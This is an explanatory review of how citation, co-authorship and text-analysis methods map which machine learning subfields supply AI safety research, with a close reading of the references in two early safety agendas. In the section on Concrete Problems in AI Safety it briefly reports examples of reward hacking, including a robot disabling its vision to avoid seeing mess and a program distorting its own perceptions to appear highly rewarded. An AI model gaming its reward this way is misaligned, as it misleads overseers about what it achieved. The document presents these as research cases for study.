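# Which machine learning subfields feed AI safety research: the evidence from citations, shared authors and text analysis

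## How references, shared authors and wording are turned into a map of research

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended or catastrophic harm. Much of it belongs to machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. Subfields of machine learning include computer vision, which deals with images; language processing, which deals with text and speech; and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Several research groups have used computers to analyse papers' references, shared authors and wording to try to find out which subfields supply safety research with ideas, methods and people.

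Any such study has to decide what counts as a safety paper, and there is no agreed definition. *How we define AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading paper repositories. ETO's staff therefore wrote their own definition and refined it by using it to label articles. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term mainly for technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended behaviour, and leaves out legal, political and social work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is broader. It covers the testing and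 control of AI systems, but also incident reporting and the screening of commercial DNA orders, so a paper on incident reporting could count as safety research under this agenda but not under CSET's definition.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, privacy and other harms of AI to people and groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophical writing about human extinction, and ethics to critical theory and the social study of science. Researchers in both fields use the word "alignment", but according to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers mostly mean keeping a system under control when its objective may be badly specified, while ethics researchers ask whose values the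 objective represents.

The main practical uses of a map are in funding and recruitment. Bengio and colleagues hope that their agenda will inform research funding. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* suggests that funders could compare a computed map with the lists experts draw up by hand, and look for neglected areas where the two differ. If safety papers draw heavily on reinforcement learning, an organisation short of safety researchers has some reason to recruit reinforcement learning students. If safety papers hardly draw on another subfield, either that subfield has little to offer or nobody has looked into it, and the map alone cannot show which.

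### Links between papers and between people

Five invented papers are enough to show the main kinds of link.

| Paper | Year | Subject | Authors | Papers it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2015 | Reinforcement learning | Ito | none in the set |
| 2 | 2016 | Computer vision | Okafor | none in the set |
| 3 | 2020 | AI safety | Lindqvist | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2020 | AI safety | Okafor, Lindqvist | 1, 2 |
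| 5 | 2022 | AI safety | Lindqvist, Haddad | 2, 3 |

Direct citation is the simplest link. An arrow runs from each paper to every paper in its reference list, and the six arrows in the table form a citation network. The arrows point back in time, so any ideas that passed between papers moved in the opposite direction. For example, the arrow from paper 3 to paper 1 means that an idea may have passed from reinforcement learning to safety.

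Bibliographic coupling joins two papers that share references. Papers 3 and 4 share two references, so their coupling strength is 2. Paper 5 shares only one reference, paper 2, with each of them. Kessler (1963) popularized the idea in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, which sorted a large number of papers by this rule and found that the resulting groups made good logical sense. Coupling is useful for papers that appear at nearly the same time, a strength noted in *Bibliometric Networks* (Havemann and Scharnhorst, 2012). For example, papers 3 and 4 came out in the same year and neither cites the other, but their reference lists are identical.

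Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, and the strength of the link is the number of later papers that do so. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, introduced it in the United States in the same year as Marshakova did in Russia. Papers 1 and 2 have a co-citation strength of 2, because papers 3 and 4 each cite both. Paper 1 is about reinforcement learning and paper 2 is about vision, but they are linked because safety authors cited them together. Papers 4 and 5 have no co-citation links because nobody has cited them yet, and a co-citation map of a young field misses its newest work for the same reason. As *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) explains, coupling is fixed once the papers are published, whereas co-citation can change with every new publication.

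Havemann and Scharnhorst use the first twelve papers on N-rays, a form of radiation that turned out not to exist, as an example. The citation network of those papers has two separate parts. Co-citation joined them only when a later review article cited papers from both. A single survey can likewise link two lines of safety research that never cite each other.

The arithmetic is short. Let $M$ be a square table of zeros and ones in which $M_{ij}=1$ if paper $i$ cites paper $j$. Then

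$$(MM^{T})_{ij} = \text{references shared by } i \text{ and } j, \qquad (M^{T}M)_{ij} = \text{papers that cite both } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $M^{T}$ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. All the coupling and co-citation figures above come out of these two products. Papers with long reference lists share more references with everybody, so mappers often divide the overlap by the number of different references in the two lists combined, a measure known as the Jaccard index. For papers 3 and 4 it is 2/2, or 1. For papers 3 and 5 it is 1/3.

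The choice of link is partly a matter of preference. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (2017), a paper on two mapping programs, favors direct citation on the grounds that indirect links probably give less accurate information about relatedness and are so numerous that they can overload the computation. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (2019) describes a measure that adds up all three links and lets the user give direct citation extra weight. It also describes an extended form of direct citation, which adds outside papers linked by citation to at least two papers in the original set.

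That extension matters for safety research. If a mapper collects only the safety papers (3, 4 and 5), the map has one arrow, from paper 5 to paper 3, and paper 4 has no links. Papers 1 and 2, which the safety papers cite, are missing. Adding them back as outside papers restores all six arrows. A corpus (the set of papers that a study collects) made up only of safety papers can show how those papers are connected, but the study must also keep their references to outside papers to show where safety research gets its ideas.

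Co-authorship links people instead of papers. Paper 4 links Okafor and Lindqvist, and paper 5 links Lindqvist and Haddad. Ito has no links, although two of the three safety papers cite Ito's work. In *Science mapping*, an encyclopedia entry on these methods, Petrovich treats co-authorship as an imperfect stand-in for collaboration, because papers sometimes name people who did not work on them and leave out people who did.

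### Grouping papers by links or by words

Thousands of papers have too many links to read from a table, so mapmakers use an algorithm to sort the papers into groups, or clusters. In one common method, which Petrovich describes, each paper starts as its own cluster and the algorithm repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. Without a stopping point, it would put every paper in one cluster. A setting called the resolution controls how fine the clusters are. The mapmaker therefore partly decides how many clusters a map has, and two areas that look separate at one setting may be one area at another.

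Research can also be mapped by its wording. A language model turns each text, usually a title and abstract, into a long list of numbers called an embedding, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, did this for papers from 13 leading AI conferences. They reduced each list to 30 numbers, then to two, which they used as coordinates on a flat map. Reducing the lists distorts the distances between texts. Petrovich gives the example of four points that all lie equally far from one another, like the corners of a pyramid with a triangular base. No flat drawing can keep all those distances equal, and one point may land in the middle, looking closer to the other three than it really is.

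Topic models also work from words. The best known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. An abstract might be 60% a topic in which "reward", "agent" and "policy" are common and 40% one in which "attack" and "image" are common. The algorithm finds topics from words that often appear together, but the user has to choose how many topics there should be. Choosing too few makes the topics vague, and choosing too many produces near-duplicates. A newer method, BERTopic, embeds the texts, clusters the embeddings and sets the number of topics automatically.

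Xie and Waltman (2023), in *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping*, grouped some 430,000 papers on heart and circulatory disease by wording, using LDA, and by references, using direct-citation clustering. The groups barely matched, and more than a third of a topic's papers fell into the same cluster, or more than a third of a cluster's papers into the same topic, in only a few exceptional cases. Wording and references capture different kinds of connection between papers, and Xie and Waltman do not conclude that either method failed, since there is no correct grouping to check against.

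The same choice arises before grouping, when the mapper decides which papers to collect. A keyword search for "safety" or "security" returns many unrelated papers and misses relevant ones that use other terms. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* used keywords to find citation clusters with a high share of trustworthy-AI papers, so it could also find papers in those clusters that didn't use the search terms.

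### Correcting for size

Large subfields collect more references than small ones because they have more papers to cite. Petrovich gives the example of two university departments that publish comparable articles, but one publishes ten times as many as the other. The larger department will have about ten times as many co-citations with any third department, without being any more similar to it.

The usual remedy is the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the share of citations a subfield receives by the share it would receive if citations were proportional to subfield size. In an invented example, safety papers make 10,000 references to machine learning papers, and vision accounts for 35% of the machine learning literature and reinforcement learning for 8%.

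| Subfield | References received | Share of papers | Expected references | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2,500 | 35% | 3,500 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 8% | 800 | 2.5 |
| All others | 5,500 | 57% | 5,700 | 0.96 |

Safety authors cite vision more than reinforcement learning in total. Relative to the size of each field, however, they cite reinforcement learning two and a half times as often as expected, and vision somewhat less than expected. The raw counts show what safety researchers mostly read, while the ratios show which fields they seek out more than size alone would explain.

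The ratio depends on what one means by size. Suppose that vision papers, still 35% of the literature, attract 45% of all the citations that machine learning papers make. Measured against that, vision should have received 4,500 references from safety papers, and its ratio drops from 0.71 to 0.56. Li and colleagues illustrate how easily the two get mixed up. To work out how often subfield $i$ would cite subfield $j$ by chance, they use the formula

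$$E_{ij} = \frac{C\,N_i N_j}{N^{2}},$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, $N$ is the number of all papers and $C$ the number of all citations. Their text, however, describes a baseline that preserves the number of citations each subfield makes and receives, which this formula does not do. Under the formula a subfield whose papers carry long reference lists gets high ratios for that reason alone.

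A few authors can also skew the ratio for a small subfield. If references were spread in proportion to papers, a subfield with 0.5% of the papers would receive 50 of the 10,000 references. If it receives 150, its ratio is 3, which is higher than reinforcement learning's, but a few authors who repeatedly cite the same papers could account for all 100 extra references.

### When a field really keeps to itself

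A field is insular when its citations or collaborations stay inside it more often than its size would predict. For citations, a natural measure is the ratio of observed to expected citations within the field, where 1.0 means no preference. Li and colleagues report ratios of about 5.3 for vision, 4.6 for language processing and 4.4 for research on the web and information retrieval. For co-authorship, the common measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group.

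Homophily, the share of co-author links that stay within a field, can be high even when researchers have no preference for their own field. In an invented network of 1,000 authors, 900 work in a large field and 100 in a small one, and all choose their co-authors at random. About 81% of the links will join two authors in the large field, 1% will join two in the small field and 18% will cross between fields, so homophily is 82%. Separate figures for each field are even more misleading, because about 82% of the links involving the large field stay inside it, compared with about 5% for the small field. This difference comes entirely from the fields' sizes, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the large field is closed and the small one open.

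A null model is a randomised version of the network. Researchers generate many of these and measure homophily in each, which shows how far the observed figure lies from what chance would give and how much chance figures vary. Roytburg and Miller use two kinds, each with 1,000 runs. One keeps the network as it is and randomly reassigns the labels "safety" and "ethics". The other keeps each author's number of links but randomly changes whom they are linked to, so that a few very prolific people cannot create the result by themselves. The fraction of random versions that exceed the real figure indicates how easily chance could have produced it.

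Checking against chance matters most for small fields, because their expected numbers of links are so low. Suppose a small field is expected to have about ten internal links in a network of 1,000. Independent random links would produce fifteen or more about one time in twelve, so a ratio of 1.5 is only weak evidence of a preference. In a real network the probability is higher, because links are created in groups, and a single paper with eight authors adds 28 of them.

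Randomly reassigning the labels cannot correct the bias that arises when studies label authors by the papers they have written, as they often do. In the set of five papers, Haddad counts as a safety author only because of paper 5, and Lindqvist partly because of it. Their link therefore joins two "safety" authors regardless of whom they prefer to work with. This way of labelling builds in some homophily, which shows up as a departure from chance.

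### Subject, authorship and borrowing

Paper 4 is about safety, but one of its co-authors, Okafor, is a vision researcher, and one of the papers it cites is about reinforcement learning. Which subfield "feeds" paper 4 depends on which of these facts is meant. Researchers can identify the paper's subject from its wording and the people behind it from co-authorship data, but they can identify what it borrowed only from its references.

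A subfield can share topics with safety research, supply it with researchers, or supply it with ideas. People often confuse these relationships, partly because the resulting maps look alike. Many safety papers could be about image classifiers even if safety research doesn't take its methods from computer vision, because the authors may be applying statistical methods from elsewhere to images. If many safety authors trained in language processing, that is evidence that the subfield supplies researchers, and good evidence if the study follows the same authors over time, but those researchers may have stopped using the methods they learned there. References are the closest thing to a record of borrowed ideas, though authors also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with influence.

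Citation-based clusters show subject areas, but they are easily mistaken for evidence of borrowing because they are built from references. The clustering uses those references only to decide which papers belong together. To measure borrowing, one has to return to the individual citations and count how many run from the cluster to papers outside it, and how many run the other way.

Li and colleagues found different patterns in the wording and citations of the same set of papers. Language processing sits somewhat apart from the other subfields on their map of wording, but it has drawn more and more on the three general machine learning conferences, with its citation ratio towards them rising from 0.6 to 1.1 between 2000 and 2024. Citations also show direction, which a map of wording cannot. Over the whole period, the ratio from vision to machine learning was 1.1, while machine learning's ratio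 to any other subfield was at most 0.3. The formula gives the same expected number in both directions, so the gap comes from the raw counts, and vision papers must have cited machine learning papers at least three times as often as the reverse.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations. They argue that writing a paper with someone shows full engagement with that person's research, whereas citations are noisy and imperfect signals of how readers received a work. They add that citations have a direction, which complicates measuring how far apart two communities are. Co-authorship is a fair choice for their question, which is about separation. But identifying which subfields supply safety research requires direction, because co-authorship doesn't show which field drew on the other's work.

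## How earlier studies traced ideas into and out of AI and language processing

Several large studies have used citations to trace ideas into and out of language processing or AI as a whole. None looks at safety papers separately, but they provide a baseline for judging whether safety research is more closed than comparable fields.

### AI's sources since 1950

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces references into and out of AI research from 1950 onwards, using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and the citations between them. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In *evolution of AI*, a short summary of the project, Frank, Wang and colleagues add that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive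 science.

The early pattern may be unreliable because AI was a tiny field in the 1950s, and a few authors with unusual interests could have produced a strong preference for art or geography. The modern pattern is based on far more papers, and it means that a shortage of references to psychology or philosophy would not by itself set safety research apart from the rest of AI.

Frank and colleagues found that other fields, including the social sciences, do not cite AI in proportion to its growing output of papers. Citations to AI can rise and still lag behind that output. Suppose AI's share of all papers rises from 1% to 4%, while its share of sociologists' references rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Sociologists now cite AI twice as often, but the observed-to-expected ratio has halved, from 0.1 to 0.05.

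Frank and colleagues suspect that AI researchers' publishing habits are part of the reason. AI researchers increasingly prefer specialised conferences to journals, more of the research comes from industry, and social scientists rarely cite either kind of work. In a blog post about the study, *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank adds that industry has overtaken universities as the hub of AI research, and he worries that the social consequences of new systems could go unnoticed until after their release. Their explanation is plausible, but company papers may also be more technical than university papers, in which case social scientists would pass over them whoever wrote them. Only comparing company and university papers on the same subjects could separate the two explanations.

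### The narrowing sources of language processing

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, studied a single field, language processing, in much more detail. They took 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in that field, and looked them up in Semantic Scholar, a database with 209 million papers and 2.5 billion citations. The Anthology papers made about 3.1 million citations and received about 1.8 million. A classifier that is right 86% of the time used the title and abstract of each paper in the database to assign it to one or more of 23 broad fields. A citation to a paper in two fields counted once for each field.

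Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. Within computer science, 11.1% of the citations went to machine learning and 27.0% to the rest of AI.

To judge whether such shares are high or low, Wahle and colleagues subtracted the share that the average field gives to the same target. They report differences of 73.9 percentage points for computer science, 6.3 for linguistics and −5.0 for psychology. One can work back from these to the average field's share, and then divide instead of subtracting:

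| Cited field | Share from language processing | Share from the average field | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% | 7.9% | +73.9 | 10.4 |
| Linguistics | 7.6% | 1.3% | +6.3 | 5.8 |
| Psychology | 2.6% | 7.6% | −5.0 | 0.3 |

Language-processing researchers cite linguistics almost six times as heavily as the average field does. Wahle and colleagues describe this as only 6.3 points above average and treat it as a sign of neglect, but the difference is small because linguistics is the smallest of the 23 fields and most fields cite it little. Their complaint is better supported for psychology, which gets about a third of the average share.

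Linguistics' share of the citations that language processing researchers made outside computer science fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, and mathematics gained much of what linguistics lost. Citations to outside fields also became a smaller part of the total, as computer science's share of all citations grew from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

Wahle and colleagues sum up the spread of citations in a single number, the Citation Field Diversity Index:

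$$\text{CFDI} = 1 - \sum_{f} p_f^{2},$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that goes to field $f$. The index is 0 if every citation goes to one field and approaches 1 if many fields receive equal shares. It equals the chance that two citations, drawn at random, point to different fields. Here is an invented field at two dates:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 80% |
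| Linguistics | 30% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 10% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 |
| Index | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Squaring the shares gives the largest field most of the weight, so the index mainly reflects how far one field dominates. It doesn't depend on which field has which share, so it would still be 0.62 if linguistics and mathematics swapped shares in the earlier column.

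The index for citations that language researchers make fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08. The abstract reports a steeper fall, from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but this seems to describe the citations that language processing receives. The body of the paper reports a similar fall for citations received, from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.42 in 2010 and then to 0.31. The smaller fall is the better measure of change in where the field gets its ideas.

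The levels of the index are also harder to accept than its direction. Wahle and colleagues put the overall index for citations made at 0.57. But if 81.8% of those citations go to computer science, the formula cannot give more than 1 − 0.818², or 0.33. They must have counted or averaged in a way the formula leaves out, so applying the formula to a safety study's totals would not give a result comparable with 0.57.

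The simplest measure of insularity is the share of a field's citations that go to its own papers. For language processing, this share rose much more, from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues accept that growth must explain part of the rise, since the field was small in the 1980s and 1990s. They still find it puzzling, because other fields have also grown without a comparable change.

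Before 2000, the most cited papers tended to have the most varied references, but in the 2010s highly cited papers drew on a narrower range of fields than less cited ones. Wahle and colleagues worry about the example this sets for newcomers, who learn from prominent papers what a reference list should look like.

### Following ideas through wording

In 2008, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning's *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* traced the history of the same field through its vocabulary. They preferred words to citations because the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that a paradigm (the framework of theory and method that scientists in a field share) limits the words they use, so a new paradigm brings a new vocabulary. Kuhn was writing about scientific revolutions, but Hall and colleagues applied his idea to the much smaller rises and falls in research topics.

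They ran LDA, the topic model described earlier, on some 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology. From a first run with 100 topics they kept the 36 that they considered relevant. They then added ten topics by choosing seed words themselves, and used all 46 as the starting point for a second run. The strength of topic $z$ in year $y$ is its average share of that year's papers:

$$\hat{p}(z \mid y) = \frac{1}{C_y} \sum_{d \in y} \hat{p}(z \mid d),$$

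where $d$ is a paper and $C_y$ is the number of papers from that year. If a year had two papers, one with 60% of its words from the topic and one with 20%, the topic's strength would be 40%.

Hall and colleagues found that a topic they labelled "probabilistic models" started to become more common around 1988. To find out how statistical methods had entered language processing, they looked at the ten papers from that year with the highest weights for this topic and a related one, classification. Six of the ten either dealt with speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition, including researchers at IBM and AT&T. Speech recognition had grown out of electrical engineering, where researchers took up statistics early. Hall and colleagues concluded that speech researchers had played an important part in bringing statistics into language processing.

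A count of citations between fields could easily miss that channel. All ten papers are in the Anthology, so a study like that of Wahle and colleagues would classify them as language processing and count later citations of their statistical methods as the field citing itself. Only the newcomers' own references to outside work would show the borrowing, and a few dozen of those would be hard to notice among millions of citations. The same could happen in safety research if reinforcement learning researchers published safety papers and later safety authors cited those instead of the original work.

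Hall and colleagues also could not tell from the wording alone how the ideas had arrived. Their topic model dated the change and picked out ten papers, but they then had to look into the authors' backgrounds by hand. Ten papers are a small sample, and Hall and colleagues did not check their account against citation data.

Topic strength also depends on which papers are in the archive. Speech recognition shows a large spike from 1989 to 1994, the same years that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a workshop on speech and natural language whose papers are in the Anthology. The topic shrank when the workshop ended. This rise and fall mainly reflects a change in which meetings the archive covered, rather than language researchers taking up speech and then losing interest.

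Hall and colleagues also measured the breadth of the field's three main conferences using entropy, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over many topics. COLING was the broadest for most of the period. ACL started out narrow, became nearly as broad in the 1990s and then narrowed somewhat. EMNLP, the newest, began with a very narrow range of topics but caught up. The three conferences also came to cover more similar topics.

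Broader conferences are compatible with the shrinking diversity of citations that Wahle and colleagues found over the same decades, because entropy here measures the range of subjects, while their index measures the range of sources. Language researchers could take on more problems while drawing their methods from fewer disciplines, and the spread of statistical methods through the field would have had that effect.

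Later data from the Anthology show a similar contrast. *The ACL OCL Corpus* (2023) uses a model to predict the share of papers on each topic from 2000 to 2021. Syntax fell from 20% to 2%, which fits the declining share of citations to linguistics. Computational social science, the study of society with computers, grew from 1% to 10%, yet Wahle and colleagues report that sociology's influence on language processing waned. If both are right, language researchers have been writing more about society without citing sociologists more, and a map based on topics would have shown a connection that is missing from the citations.

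### Opening and closing among AI's subfields

Li and colleagues, whose map of wording and citations appeared earlier, come to a more optimistic conclusion than Wahle and colleagues. They argue that AI's subfields now depend less on their own literature and more on outside disciplines. Their 106,622 papers date from 2000 to 2024 and fall into five subfields, which they define by conference:

| Subfield | Conferences | Papers |
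|---|---|---|
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 23,135 |
| Language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 |
| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 |

Their first piece of evidence is the observed-to-expected ratio for citations within each subfield, which they say fell gradually overall. They single out general AI, where the ratio dropped from 2.0 to 0.4, and vision, where it rose from 4.1 to 6.2.

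AAAI and IJCAI accept work on every kind of AI, and an AAAI paper on image recognition will probably cite the vision conferences. This may help explain why the ratio is only 0.4, well below chance. The fall in the ratio may therefore reflect the growth of specialised conferences more than a new openness among researchers. A study that defined safety research by one broad conference could get a low ratio for the same reason.

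Vision's ratio has a different problem, in that part of the field's apparent insularity just reflects longer reference lists, or lists with more papers from these conferences. Vision accounts for 27% of the papers. If its papers made as many citations as everyone else's, the ratio could not exceed 3.7, even if they cited only other vision papers. But the ratio for the whole period was about 5.3. Because the formula corrects only for the number of papers, vision papers must have made at least 40% more citations per paper than the average. The rise from 4.1 to 6.2 could have the same cause, at least in part.

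The second measure is the entropy of each paper's references across academic disciplines. Machine learning has the highest value, about 1.9, and the other four subfields are all around 1.5. If Li and colleagues used natural logarithms, 1.9 corresponds to references spread evenly over nearly seven disciplines, and 1.5 to between four and five. They attribute machine learning's lead to its use of statistics, which supplies about 30% of its outside sources. But they report that entropy remained largely unchanged over the 25 years. Growing reliance on other disciplines should have raised it, so this result counts against the paper's main conclusion.

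The discipline labels look unreliable too. According to Li and colleagues, computational mechanics, signal processing and aerospace engineering together supply over 40% of the outside knowledge used in vision. Signal processing is a plausible source, but it is hard to believe that vision researchers draw so heavily on the other two. OpenAlex, the database they used, labels papers automatically and probably put many ordinary computing papers in the wrong discipline.

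Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, find little sign of openness between research communities. They studied 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in language processing, vision and machine learning, with machine learning represented by NeurIPS alone. They extracted sentences in which authors claim a result, admit a limitation or propose future work, rather than counting citations. After a language model checked each claim against the surrounding text, they linked the paper to others on similar subjects, such as one that might overcome the limitation, which gave 573,126 links. Papers were linked to their own community more often than they would be if every paper were an equally likely target, and most pairs of communities were linked less often than that. Language processing and vision were the furthest apart.

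The program finds partners partly by similarity of wording, so it will tend to pair papers from the same community, and some of the separation comes from the method. A majority of three annotators confirmed about 80% of the labels in a sample of 300 links, but that does not remove this bias. Muntakim and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the result, because they found the same pattern in ordinary citations between the papers.

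Li and colleagues' results conflict with those of Wahle and colleagues less than their conclusions do, because the two teams drew the boundaries between fields differently. When a language researcher cites a machine learning paper instead of a linguistics paper, the diversity index falls because one more citation goes to computer science. In the five-subfield comparison, the same choice strengthens the flow from language processing to machine learning. Both changes occurred, which suggests that language researchers turned away from other sciences and towards the rest of computer science. The entropy measure splits computer science into several disciplines, so a paper that cites information systems instead of linguistics can keep the same entropy. This helps explain why entropy stayed level while the diversity index fell.

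A field can also give itself a larger share of its citations while that share falls relative to the field's share of all papers. For example, a field that has 2% of all papers and gives itself 20% of its citations has a ratio of 10. If it grows to 10% of all papers and gives itself 40% of its citations, its raw share doubles, as language processing's did between 2000 and 2020, but its ratio drops to 4.

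### Which baseline fits safety research

Ratios are only comparable if the sets of papers behind them are similar. In the five-subfield comparison, language papers cite one another 4.6 times as often as expected. The Anthology makes up less than 0.04% of Semantic Scholar, so the 40% share that Wahle and colleagues found is more than a thousand times what size alone would produce. The difference comes mostly from Semantic Scholar's many papers in medicine, chemistry and other distant fields, which language researchers would never cite. A ratio for safety papers within machine learning should therefore be compared with the 4.6 for language or the 5.3 for vision, while a ratio measured against all of science needs a different comparison.

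Raw shares avoid this problem but depend heavily on a field's size. By 2022 language processing's share of citations to itself had reached the average for the 23 broad fields, although it is a much smaller field. Even linguistics has 880,043 papers, more than eleven times as many as the Anthology, and its self-citation share peaked at about 33% in 2010. Language processing is therefore more closed for its size than linguistics. Its 40% self-citation share is also a lower bound, because any language processing paper published outside the Anthology counts as outside the field.

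Subfields of language processing may be a closer match for safety research than whole disciplines are. Wahle and colleagues sorted the Anthology papers into subfields by common two-word phrases in their titles, and found that the share of citations staying inside a subfield varied enormously:

| Subfield | Citations to itself |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | 65.7% |
| Summarisation | 49.6% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47.4% |
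| Shared tasks (organised competitions) | 22.7% |
| Applications | 16.5% |
| Ethics | 6.1% |

Papers on machine learning for language processing are about as numerous as those on translation but cite one another much less, so size doesn't fully explain how often a field cites itself. Age probably matters as well. In *The ACL OCL Corpus*, ethics is a very small topic that starts only in 2016, so ethics papers had little earlier work on the topic to cite. Safety research is also young, so if 30% of its citations stayed inside the field, that would be a stronger sign of insularity than the same figure for machine translation.

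## What two founding research agendas cite, and how one researcher ranked the subfields

Citation databases record who cited whom, but not why. The reference lists of two early AI safety agendas are short enough to check by hand how each source was used. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed experiments on accidents in machine learning. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the theoretical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors worked. The two papers cite very few of the same sources.

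### Five problems and 170 references

Amodei and colleagues describe five ways an office-cleaning robot could go wrong. It might knock over a vase to clean faster (a side effect), or switch off its vision so it finds no mess (reward hacking). People might be too busy to judge its work often enough to teach it what they want (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

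| Problem | Works cited | Main fields they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | 63 | Statistics, econometrics, causal inference, language processing |
| Reward hacking | 26 | Theory of reinforcement learning, online advertising, evolutionary computing |
| Safe exploration | 17 | Reinforcement learning, control theory |
| Side effects | 12 | Control theory, operations research, information theory, reinforcement learning |
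| Scalable oversight | 10 | Reinforcement learning, language processing |

Seven works each appear under two problems, so the discussions of the five problems cite 121 different works. The other 49 of the 170 references appear only in the introductory sections and a survey of related efforts.

The borrowing is clearest for distributional shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Amodei and colleagues take one remedy from a 2000 statistics paper by Shimodaira. It weights each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0(x)$ is how common such an input was in training and $p^*(x)$ is how common it is in use. If noisy recordings made up 10% of a speech system's training data but make up 50% of its input in use, each noisy recording gets a weight of five. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which Amodei and colleagues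 call a strong and untestable assumption. They therefore also draw on econometrics, where Hansen's generalised method of moments (1982) estimates some features of a distribution and leaves the rest unspecified.

Most of the sources on safe exploration come from reinforcement learning. In 2012, for example, Moldovan and Abbeel worked out how a program could explore while staying among states it could return from. Amodei and colleagues also cite a book on H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, but say only that it seems related.

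In discussing side effects, Amodei and colleagues consider penalising programs for gaining empowerment, a measure from information theory of how far an agent's actions can influence its future state. Salge and colleagues reviewed the measure in 2014, and other researchers had used it as a reward. Amodei and colleagues add that the penalty would not quite work, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence. They also cite a 1999 control theory paper by Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry on keeping a system within safe states, an approach that one of their own suggestions resembles.

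Research on reward hacking draws on a wider mix of fields. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit that keeps time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. In 2011, Ring and Orseau showed in theory how a learning program could distort its own perceptions so that it appeared to earn high rewards. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues cite Dayan and Hinton's 1993 work on programs that delegate to other programs, and a 2009 language-processing paper by Mintz and colleagues on learning from cheap, imprecise labels.

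The number of references is a weak measure of how much a field contributed. More than half of the 121 works concern distributional shift, so a simple count would make statistics look like the main source of safety research. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, but they cite only 17 works on it because they saw no need to repeat two existing surveys. On side effects and reward hacking, they had less earlier work to cite.

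A citation count can also miss the most important source. The discussion of scalable oversight centres on a form of reinforcement learning in which the program has access to its reward only occasionally. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this part draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them. The reference list names only the blog that carried the essay, so a database built from reference lists would record the ten published works and probably miss the essay.

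Some references may be there to persuade readers. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and called for grounding it in real machine learning research. Authors with that aim have a reason to cite a lot of machine learning research, including work they noticed only after forming their own ideas.

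### An agenda built on logic and decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein asked what theory people would need before they could trust a machine more intelligent than themselves. Their 56 references include one paper from a major machine learning conference, Ng and Russell (2000) on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

Most of their other sources are older and more mathematical. To describe how a program should model a world that contains it, they start from Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction and Hutter's later extension of it to programs that act. Both theories treat the program as separate from its environment, and Soares and Fallenstein ask what would replace them if it were not. On logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, they cite Łoś (1955) and Gaifman (1964), who studied how to assign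 probabilities to logical sentences. They cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems because these limit how far a program can prove the soundness of a successor that reasons the same way.

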